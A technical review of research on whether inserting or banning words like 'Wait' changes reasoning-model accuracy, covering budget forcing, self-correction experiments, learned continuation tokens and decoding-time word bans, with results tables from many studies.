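The best-known chart in *s1* shows accuracy climbing steadily as the model uses more thinking tokens. *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, July 2025) showed that most of the climb comes from the upper limit on those tokens and very little from adding "Wait". A 500-token limit cuts off nearly every solution, while an 8,000-token limit cuts off few, so accuracy is higher at 8,000. Any model whose solutions are cut off at low limits will produce the same kind of curve. Wu got one from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had no fine-tuning on long reasoning traces.

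Wu then tested the extensions separately on AIME 2024, with two or three runs per model:

| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

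R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the most relevant model here because it is the one trained on text full of "Wait". It was run three times on 30 problems, and 20 of the 90 answers were wrong at first. Adding the first "Wait" changed one of the 90 answers and left the number of correct answers the same. After the second, more than half of its responses repeated the previous one word for word, as did 87% of DeepSeek-V3's. Some of the repeated solutions began with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this", though no re-checking followed.

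For these four models, Wu changed the original method by adding "Wait" after the complete response instead of inside the trace, then sending the whole conversation back. Because the model had already written its final answer, it may have been more likely to repeat itself.

Extending the s1 model's own outputs with repeated "Wait"s can also switch its answers between right and wrong. The first "Wait" led it to solve one more problem, and the second led it to get that problem wrong but solve another. Its score later rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because its answer to one problem kept switching. Wu illustrates this with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model first picks 9.11, corrects itself after one "Wait", and returns to 9.11 after the next. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which "Wait" should be the last. Wu tried to reduce the repetition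 by raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, but this mostly made the answers worse.

### Better reasoning or more scatter

The damage is easier to see with more extensions. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) applied budget forcing repeatedly to three models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest scored 82.2% on GSM8K with its natural traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other two models on GSM8K, and for all three on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

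Their explanation is that "Wait" makes the answers more scattered without making the reasoning better. They illustrate it with a simple model in which an answer is a point on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance s², and the reward is another bell curve, with variance r², centred at a distance D from the middle of the model's answers. The average reward is then

E = 1/√(2π(r² + s²)) · exp(−D² / (2(r² + s²)))

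Raising s² brings the exponent closer to zero, because more of the answers reach the region where the reward is high. But it also shrinks the fraction in front, because the answers spread over regions where there is no reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best variance, s² = D² − r². With D = 3 and r = 1, the average reward is 0.004 when the model always gives the same answer, peaks at 0.081 when s² is 8, and falls to 0.038 when s² is 99. The centre of the model's answers is the same in all three cases, so the improvement comes entirely from scatter. If D is smaller than r, any added scatter lowers the average reward.

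Ghosal and colleagues checked this against a real model by sampling several final answers after each "Wait" and measuring their entropy. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's entropy first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Entropy then rose to 3.0 while accuracy fell below its starting level.

The account explains the decline well, but the rise less convincingly. A model that gets 82.2% of GSM8K right already favours the correct answer on most problems, so extra scatter should mostly lower its accuracy. To reach 87.3%, the model had to correct at least 29% of its wrong answers, and more if the extra text spoiled any right ones. Random changes to a numerical answer would rarely produce the correct number, so some of that early gain is probably real correction, though some could also come from the model finishing more often in a format the grader accepts.

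Ghosal and colleagues also tested whether the same token budget works better when it is split across several independent traces and the answer is chosen by majority vote. With 16,000 tokens on GSM8K, voting brought the small model to about 92% accuracy, 22 points higher than a single extended trace. Of those 22 points, 17 arose because the single trace had been extended so far past its best length. Voting beat the best extended trace by about 5 points, but used about fifteen times as many tokens.

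Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that extending a trace beats voting. But they compared extended traces from s1-32B with votes among answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which lacked s1-32B's reasoning fine-tuning, so the difference between the models could explain the result.

### The same procedure with a different token

If only the extra computation mattered, it shouldn't make much difference what replaces the end-of-thinking token. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) tested this in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* by changing only what they inserted. Besides the usual words, they tried the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again" and a new token that isn't a word.

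A model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Ringel and colleagues gave the new token the embedding of "Wait" as a starting point. They then adjusted those numbers by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct and properly formatted answers, and left the rest of the model alone. With up to three forced continuations, accuracy was as follows:

| Inserted at the stop | Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen-7B, GSM8K | Llama-8B, GSM8K | Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 |
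|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 78.1% | 88.8% | 78.4% | 46.1% |
| "Critique…" instruction | 76.1% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 46.4% |
| "Alternatively" | 78.8% | 89.3% | 79.8% | 46.5% |
| "Hmm" | 79.5% | 91.2% | 85.2% | 47.2% |
| "Wait" | 80.1% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 47.2% |
| Learned token | 83.7% | 94.9% | 93.8% | 46.8% |

All three models are distilled versions of R1. The researchers sampled each GSM8K problem 6 times and each AIME problem 64 times, so the standard errors are under one point and the evidence is much better than that from the original string comparison.

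On GSM8K, inserting "Wait" or "Hmm" when the model tries to stop helps, while an explicit instruction to criticise the previous step doesn't. The learned token helps two to three times as much as "Wait". So "Wait" does more than keep the trace open, but it isn't the best possible trigger. The most common words after the learned token are ones that begin a recheck. In one example, the model calculates that a farmer earns $7,938 a week from eggs, then continues after the token with "no, let me try that again" and reaches the correct answer of $294.

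This still doesn't fully separate the effect of the trigger from that of the extra computation, because the learned token also produced longer traces. Ringel and colleagues found that the token did better even among traces of similar length, but the model determines those lengths itself, so the comparison has the same weakness as the observational ones. Separating the two effects would also require fixing the number of added tokens.

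On AIME 2024, nothing inserted into Qwen-7B's traces made a difference larger than the noise. One possible reason is the 9,216-token limit on traces. On problems this hard, many traces probably reached the limit before the model tried to stop, so there was no attempt to block.

The measured effect of adding "Wait" depended on how answers were graded. Under a strict check that looked for the answer in a set format, adding "Wait" three times lowered Qwen-1.5B's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 62.9%. When another language model judged the answers that the strict check couldn't read, it raised the score from 78.1% to 80.1%. Adding "Wait" made the model follow the answer format less reliably but get slightly more answers right. Small gains and losses from budget forcing are hard to trust unless the paper explains how it graded the answers.

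### Extra computation without words

A more extreme control is to add tokens with no meaning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave large open models a question followed by filler, then asked for the answer immediately. The filler was a row of dots, numbers counting up from one, or the letters of the alphabet. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On questions that required one remembered fact and an addition, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%.

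A row of dots contains no checking, reconsidering or expression of doubt, so extra tokens can improve answers purely through the computation they allow. The benefit levels off and then declines at very long lengths. Filler placed before the question doesn't help, and numbers or letters in scrambled order gave about 10 points less than the same filler in order. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on a letter puzzle and nothing on addition.

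Brauer and colleagues used questions that the models had to answer without any written working, where even fifty extra tokens are a large increase. A reasoning model that has just written 5,000 tokens could already have used more computation before it tried to stop, and fifty more dots would probably add little. After "Wait", the model can also write down a new intermediate result and build on it, which it can't do in a row of dots. The closest thing to a filler test at the stopping point is the *s1* condition in which the software blocked the stop and appended nothing, and there the extra computation came with lower accuracy.

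### When the extra text doesn't help

Some models stop early because of how they learned to reason. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether adding "Wait" makes such a model continue reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B was trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and no reward for unfinished solutions. Within that limit, the trained model did much better than the original. When both could use up to 64,000 tokens, it scored 30 points lower on AIME problems, using about 5,000 tokens on average compared with the original's 27,000.

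The researchers then removed the trained model's final answer, appended "Wait" and let the model continue, repeating this up to four times. This added about 2,600 tokens per problem. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

Zavidnyi and colleagues take this as a sign that training had changed the reasoning and not just when the model stopped. They may be right, but the test is weaker than it looks. Even with "Wait" added, the model used only about 7,500 tokens on AIME, just over a quarter of what the original model used. Each "Wait" led to a short recheck of about 650 tokens. The experiment shows that adding the word can't restore long exploration in this model, but it doesn't show what effect 20,000 more tokens of real exploration would have had.

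Budget forcing can also cut traces short, which helped the original model much more than adding "Wait" did. When the software stopped the model's traces at about 4,000 tokens and made it answer, accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 60%, compared with 4% under ordinary generation with the same total token limit, so the model could often have answered long before it stopped writing.

Outside mathematics and programming, even a single forced "wait" can do harm. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, inserted the word once as a model was about to finish reasoning about a translation, which often lengthened the trace by 100 to 200 tokens. Across eight models, four quality measures and two length limits, 55 of the 64 scores fell. The measures overlap, so these aren't 64 independent results, but the direction is clear. A translation has no single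 correct answer that a recheck could recover, and rechecking may replace a good phrase with a worse one.

However, Li and colleagues got better translations by asking models to improve their own finished drafts. Most models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters improved on their drafts when given 500 or 1,000 thinking tokens for the revision. A clear task and a complete draft seem to make extra computation more useful than a bare "wait" does.

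### A second pass when the model is uncertain

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also got their 8.4-point gain on MATH-500 from a second pass, using a cue that began with "Wait". The same cue gained only 0.45 points on cryptic crosswords and about 0.01 points on Rush Hour.

A second attempt changes some answers by chance. If it were no more accurate than the first, changes from wrong to right would be about as common as changes from right to wrong. In crosswords, there were 5,380 changes from wrong to right and 5,004 from right to wrong. In mathematics, improvements outnumbered losses by more than two to one, so the second attempt was more accurate there, though this doesn't show whether adding "Wait" caused the improvement.

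The mathematics result also depends heavily on how weak the model was. The second pass corrected 23% of the wrong answers and made 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with accuracy above about 51% would have become less accurate.

One way around this is to use the cue only where the first answer is likely to be wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report larger gains among the fifth of answers with the highest entropy, and recommend using uncertainty to decide when the model should reconsider. They gave the cue on every problem and sorted the results by entropy afterwards. This shows where a second pass helps most, but not that uncertainty makes the model more responsive to "Wait". If uncertain answers are more often wrong, correcting the same share of wrong answers would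 produce a larger gain among them. A second pass without "Wait" might also produce a larger gain there.

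## Adding "Wait" after a mistake

Budget forcing adds "Wait" wherever a model stops, often when there is no mistake to correct. The word is more likely to help directly after a known mistake. Reported gains are much larger in experiments that add it there, and these experiments are the best evidence that the word itself can cause a better answer.

### The same error in two places

A model that fails to correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these cases, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong answer either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model explains at length that the sum is 2 when the user gives the wrong answer, but ends its turn without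 correcting it when the same sentence is in its own reply.

Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's output) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often whether the error is in the user's message or its own output, and 1 if it never recovers from the error in its own output. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, correctly answered 65.2% of GSM8K problems when the error was in the user's message but only 1.9% when it was in its own output, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971.

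Tsui tested 14 open models that were not reasoning models, or that had their reasoning mode switched off. There were three sets of errors: wrong answers to 286 trivial questions, errors that GPT-4.1 had planted in 1,313 GSM8K solutions, and 448 solutions to harder problems with mistakes that a language model had really made. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Appending "Wait" to the error in the model's own output reduced it by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less:

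| Where the error is, and what follows it | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output, nothing | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's output, "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Model's output, "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's output, "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message, nothing | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Some of the gain probably comes from the model continuing at all, since without an added word it may end its turn. To measure how much, Tsui would have needed to test a neutral word, but all three words tested signal a change of course. The choice of word also matters, because all three keep the model writing, yet "Wait" beat "But" by 18.5 points on GSM8K. "Wait" may do better partly because it triggers longer rechecks, but that would still be an effect of the word.

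Reasoning models had small blind spots, and sometimes negative ones. Adding "Wait" brought some ordinary models close to their level. Averaged over the three sets, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 56.7% to 90.2% with "Wait", while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8% without it. The test only measures recovery from an error that is already there, so this doesn't show that V3 is as good as R1 at solving problems from scratch.

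The reasoning models didn't all use "Wait" to recover. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, began its continuation with "Wait" after 73% of the GSM8K errors. R1's most common opening was "But", at 27%, and Qwen3-32B's was "The".

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median example contains no correction markers in several common chat-model training datasets, but 170 in OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them not about mathematics, reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy after an error in its own output rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. A small part of the reduction came from a drop in the other accuracy in the ratio, measured after an error in the user's message, from 65.2% to 55.6%.

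### Two routes to a correction

The two versions of each problem differ only in whose turn contains the error, so any difference in the model's activations must come from that. Tsui recorded the activations h at the last token of the error and averaged the difference over N problems:

d = (1/N) Σ (h_own output − h_user's message)

Tsui calls this average the conversational-role direction. Subtracting it while the model processes its own error should make the error look more like something the user wrote. In Llama, subtracting three times d at layer 13 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%. Subtracting five times d raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than half of the 65.2% that Llama reached when the user had made the error. On the trivial questions, however, increasing the strength from three to five lowered accuracy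 from 48.6% to 27.3%, and Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting itself.

Appending "Wait" hardly made the activations shift as they would if the model treated its own text as the user's. The shift was equivalent to a strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B, yet both models corrected many more errors after the word. "Wait" therefore seems to work mostly through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that models learn this response in pre-training, from text in which such words come before a re-evaluation. The measurement covers one direction at one layer in two fairly small models, so it makes the user-text explanation unlikely but doesn't establish another.

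### Models that have only learned to continue text

If Tsui's suggestion is right, "Wait" should work on models that have had no chat training. Researchers at Essential AI had already tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using 40 checkpoints saved during the pre-training of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint a question and a corrupted solution that led to a wrong answer, appended "Wait," and let it continue. For example, an early 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued one puzzle with "Wait, we forgot the cow!"

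On a revised version of GSM8K, they compared "Wait," with two alternatives: appending nothing, and appending "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy was lowest with nothing and highest with the admission. The result for "Wait," lay in between and closely followed a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e · A + (1 − e) · B

Here e is the share of continuations that openly acknowledge a mistake, A is the accuracy after the full admission, and B is the share of problems that the model gets right with nothing appended and without acknowledging a mistake. If e is 40%, A is 60% and B is 20%, the formula gives 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, or 36%.

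So when "Wait," led a model to acknowledge the mistake, the model did about as well as if the acknowledgment had already been in the text. Otherwise it did about as well as if the researchers had added nothing. As pre-training went on, the share e grew, and models also corrected more errors with nothing appended, so the word helped but wasn't necessary.

Comparing "Wait," with nothing added is a proper intervention, but the evidence that "Wait," helps by getting the model to acknowledge its mistake is weaker. The researchers didn't control which mistakes a model acknowledged, and models probably acknowledge the ones that are easiest to find and fix.

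### A model's own mistakes are harder

The model didn't make most of these errors itself, and it would never have made many of them. To see how much this matters, Tsui collected mistakes that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case adding "Wait" could help little.

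The OLMo-2 results support the same conclusion. The models corrected at least one planted error in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, but at least one of their own errors in 154. The questions used to test their own errors were unusually hard, since the researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. Models seem to learn to admit an error more easily than to fix it. On the revised GSM8K, the amount of pre-training correlated at 0.75 with how often a model acknowledged its own mistake but only at 0.32 with how often it reached the right answer.

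Neither result applies directly to reasoning models. They already recover from most of Tsui's planted errors without help, so fewer easy mistakes remain that adding "Wait" could help correct.

### When nothing is wrong

Every trial so far contains an error that makes the original answer wrong, so a word that made models change their answers indiscriminately would do well. None of these trials tests what "Wait" does after a correct step.

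Kou and colleagues ran that comparison with a neutral word as the control. They took 300 partly finished solutions that were correct so far, cut them at points where the model had gone on without revising anything, and inserted "Wait," or "Next," or one of several other words. The model then continued each solution four times. Another language model, which did not see the inserted word, judged whether the next three sentences revised the step. For OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning, it reported these shares of revisions:

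| Inserted after a correct step | Base model | Final RL-Zero checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |

If the results are taken at face value, adding "Wait," makes the final checkpoint revise correct steps about four times as often as adding "Next," does, and "Hold on," has the same effect. The judge's labels also show a 36-point gap between "Wait," and "Next," in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which almost never produces "wait" on its own. That would fit Tsui's idea that the association comes from ordinary pre-training text.

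But Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive, because neither of their ways of measuring a revision proved reliable. When a panel of people labelled 40 of the continuations, the judge had caught only 27% of the revisions they found. With a second judge, the gap between "Wait," and "Next," at the final checkpoint was 6 points instead of 15. The researchers had also planned a check without a judge, which looked for a changed number in the continuation. It showed no difference between the two words (−1.2 points, 95% interval −4.5 to 2.0). However, a third model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes that this check had flagged, so the result is weak evidence that the two words have the same effect.

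Even a reliable count of revisions wouldn't show whether the final answer gets worse, because a model can question a correct step, redo it and get the same number.

### How often continuing loses a correct answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the final answer directly by comparing two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The commitment is the chance that the early-exit answer is correct, which is the answer the model gives if the software stops its reasoning there and makes it answer. The verdict is the chance that the final answer is correct if the model continues. Stopping is better only where the commitment is higher than the verdict.

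In one experiment, researchers found 379 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct early-exit answer to a MATH-500 problem, and had the model continue four times from each. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses came mostly from a few problems. At points where the model's original trace had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

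At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a false admission of error into the trace. The insertion began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and then gave a wrong answer as the correction. Where possible, they used a wrong answer the model had itself produced on that problem. When the model had to answer immediately, it gave the inserted answer 64.4% of the time and the right one only 32.2% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, the insertion had almost no effect on its final answer, which was right 93.6% of the time, against 94.4% without the insertion.

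This is a much stronger push than a bare "Wait", and it still did little harm. But this model could solve all the problems within about 2,000 tokens, and it had room to work the answer out again. The second pass in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiment turned 23% of right answers wrong, perhaps because their weaker model's right answers were easier to overturn.

Zhou and colleagues also found that continuing to reason corrects more answers than it spoils. They followed the same unfinished traces from one checkpoint to the next between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The gains in early-exit accuracy totaled 8.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy among unfinished traces fell over that range, but only because the traces for easier problems had already finished. Even using the right answers to stop each trace at its best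 checkpoint would have added only 1.8 and 2.5 points for the two models.

### Why the average effect can be close to zero

"Wait" can therefore help a lot after an error the model is able to fix, and probably does little harm after a firmly held right answer. A model's tendency to fix wrong answers also seems partly separate from its tendency to give up right ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studied models whose users pushed back on their answers, and trained a classifier on a model's activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. Adding the classifier to the model's initial confidence didn't improve predictions of which right answers the model would abandon.

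The average effect of adding the word then depends on how often there is something to fix. The earlier formula for the value of checking, (1 − a) · f − a · b, works here too, where a is the share of answers already right and f and b now cover only the repairs and losses that the word adds. Tsui's GSM8K result gives f = 0.61 for planted errors. For a model's own errors, 0.05 is a plausible guess, if "Wait" recovers about as many as moving the error to the user's message does. The false-admission experiment suggests a b of about 0.01. These values come from different models, so the results are only rough:

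| Already right | Change in accuracy, planted errors | Change in accuracy, own errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +30.0 points | +2.0 points |
| 80% | +11.4 points | +0.2 points |
| 95% | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

This would explain why "Wait" can produce gains of 60 points in Tsui's test and almost none in budget forcing. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B already had 78% of its AIME answers right before Wu added "Wait". The values for models' own errors give an expected gain of 0.3 points, or about a third of one answer in Wu's 90, and Wu found no change.

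*Oops, Wait* (2026) divides uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the point in a trace where the probability of the right answer jumps. Before the jump, the model typically uses the word to reconsider its reasoning or explore alternatives, while later uses mostly double-check or restate a solution it already has. Budget forcing adds "wait" at the end of the trace, where the model is least likely to have a mistake it can still fix.

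## Banning the words

If a model's best answers depend on writing "Wait", blocking the word should make its answers worse. Software can block the word without retraining the model.

### How to stop a model from writing a word

The strictest method sets a token's score to minus infinity at every step, as budget forcing does with the end-of-thinking token. A gentler one subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the score of every word on a list S. If the listed words have a total probability P(S) at some step, the new probabilities are

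p′(v) = p(v) / [1 − P(S)(1 − e^(−λ))] for a word that is not on the list

p′(v) = e^(−λ) · p(v) / [1 − P(S)(1 − e^(−λ))] for a word that is

An outright ban is the limit in which e^(−λ) is zero. Suppose only "Wait" is on the list, and the model has four possible next words:

| Next word | Normal | Penalty of 1 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 50.0% | 26.9% | 0% |
| "So" | 25.0% | 36.6% | 50.0% |
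| "But" | 15.0% | 21.9% | 30.0% |
| "Therefore" | 10.0% | 14.6% | 20.0% |

The ban raises the probability of every other word by the same factor. "But", another common way to open a recheck, therefore becomes twice as likely.

A ban matters most where the model was nearly certain to write the word. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, examined the 100 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that used "wait" most often. Where the model wrote "wait", it had given the word an average probability of 0.88. Banning the word at such a point forces the model to continue in a way it would normally choose only 12% of the time. These responses are an extreme sample, and some are probably stuck in loops, but they show how far a ban can push a model from its usual text.

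When a word spans several tokens, Yu and colleagues block only the last one. If "Alternatively" consists of three tokens, the model can generate the first two but must then complete the fragment in some other way.

An experimenter can also ask the model to avoid the words. Yu and colleagues told models to use "formal, objective language only" and listed the words to avoid. This was unreliable, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it sometimes made models use "wait" more often.

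### NoWait

The best-known ban is NoWait, from Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They compiled a list of 17 frequent words from QwQ-32B's traces on AIME 2025. It includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "check", "verify", "another", "now", "any" and "but". They banned every token that contained one of these words, except for false matches such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh"), which they excluded by hand. Models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and an unfinished trace counted as wrong.

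Accuracy in percent, before and after the ban, was as follows for three large or heavily trained models, with the reduction in length in brackets:

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (31%) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (29%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (14%) |

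Five of the nine scores rose and four fell, and the traces became shorter every time. Each AIME score comes from five runs on 30 problems, so a gap of two points is three answers out of 150. These models can reason without "Wait", but they do need to write their reasoning out. When Wang and colleagues had them skip most of the trace instead, QwQ-32B fell from 73.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-32B from 81.3% to 25.3%.

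The ban did more harm elsewhere. Qwen3-32B lost 6 points on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, lost 7 points on a visual reasoning test called EMMA-mini while its traces became 60% shorter. The largest losses in mathematics were in smaller models that had learned to reason mainly by imitating the traces of others:

| Change in accuracy, in points | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
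|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.8 | −5.3 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.0 | −4.7 | −14.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.8 | −4.7 | −13.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | +0.5 | −8.7 | −11.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.0 | −8.0 | −8.7 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to training. They think a model that learned by copying whole traces depends on the structure these words provide, while a model trained by reinforcement learning can do without it. Size alone doesn't explain the losses, since Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-14B both have 14 billion parameters. But the contrast within the Qwen3 family is less certain. Without the ban, Qwen3-32B scored 66.7% on AIME 2025, below all three smaller Qwen3 models, which scored 70.0% to 78.0%. If that score was unusually low, the ban's true effect on Qwen3-32B was a drop of more than two points.

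There was also no control that banned other common words. Forbidding "check", "now" and "any" could hurt a small model simply because it has to avoid common words.

### Banning only some uses

A ban on "wait" can be selective. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied R1-Zero, tried to remove only the rechecks that confirm what the model has just written. They found that models assign a lower probability to the first word of a confirming recheck than to the first word of other reflections. So they banned "wait" only at steps where its probability fell below a threshold.

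They tested five models on four sets of mathematics problems with a 32,000-token limit. These are the results for two thresholds:

| Model | Traces shorter, threshold 0.3 | AIME 2024, threshold 0.3 | Traces shorter, threshold 0.9 | AIME 2024, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.5% | −4.2 points | 18.7% | −3.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.7% | +6.3 points | 17.2% | −3.7 points |
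| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.6% | +1.7 points | 12.2% | −4.1 points |
| QwQ-32B | 2.6% | −0.8 points | 9.6% | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7% | +1.7 points | 8.4% | −1.6 points |

At 0.3, the AIME scores move in both directions and average to a small gain, which looks like noise. At 0.9, which keeps only the uses the model was almost certain to produce, all five scores fall. No single drop is convincing with 30 problems and eight attempts at each, but the shared direction suggests the effect may be real. Averaged over all four problem sets, the loss at 0.9 is never more than 1.1 points. Removing a "wait" that the model was unlikely to produce seems to do little harm, while some of the more likely ones may help on hard problems.

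Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) used the fixed penalty in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*. They mainly studied quantized models, which store their parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Aggressive quantization makes reasoning models less accurate and more long-winded. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at full precision takes about 1,100 tokens to find the largest eight-digit binary number, which is 255. A 3-bit version also reaches 255, but then writes "Wait, but maybe 'eight-digit' means something else?" and never finishes.

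Lotfi and colleagues had a language model classify the small model's errors on MATH-500. At full precision, the small model got 72 problems wrong, and in 19 of them it had reached the right answer without committing to it. The 3-bit version got 265 wrong, 139 of them in this way. Penalising 50 markers in the 3-bit version, among them "Wait", "But" and "perhaps", reduced these errors from 139 to 58 and the total to 194. Other errors rose slightly, from 126 to 136.

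Across six quantized versions of this model and five benchmarks, penalties from 0.5 to 4 shortened the traces by 12% to 23% on average, and accuracy held or rose slightly. In the controls, a penalty on 50 random tokens changed almost nothing, while a penalty on mathematical symbols made the traces up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. When the researchers reversed the sign to make the markers more likely, traces grew by up to 445% and accuracy fell by up to 34 points. Making these words more or less likely therefore changes the length of the trace, so they don't merely accompany long traces.

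The paper also lists accuracy gains of 0.8 to 3.4 points for five models at full precision, with traces 6% to 10% shorter. Those gains are weak evidence because Lotfi and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths for each model and reported the one with the best accuracy. The best of eight random results lies about 1.4 standard deviations above their average. The standard deviations were 1.2 to 2.0 points, so picking the best result would produce gains of roughly 1.7 to 2.8 points even if the penalty did not improve accuracy. The 6.2-point gain of the 3-bit model is too large to explain this way.

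### Shorter traces and a tight limit

Yu and colleagues banned their full list of about 30 markers, which includes "I" and "Let" but not "But" or "However". With this ban and their two control bans, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the following accuracy on the first attempt:

| Banned words | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
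| Markers | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| Random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| Equally frequent words | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |

This model did better with the markers banned than with the control words banned on all four tests, and better than with no words banned on three. The control words are not quite neutral, because they include "total", "value", "number" and "result", which are useful in mathematics.

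In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, banning the markers lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.1% to 10.1%. In the controls, banning equally frequent words lowered it to 10.0%, and banning random words lowered it to 7.3%. Because all three bans lowered the small model's accuracy, the loss from banning markers isn't evidence that "Wait" in particular was helping. The losses in the NoWait experiments could also come from banning words in general.

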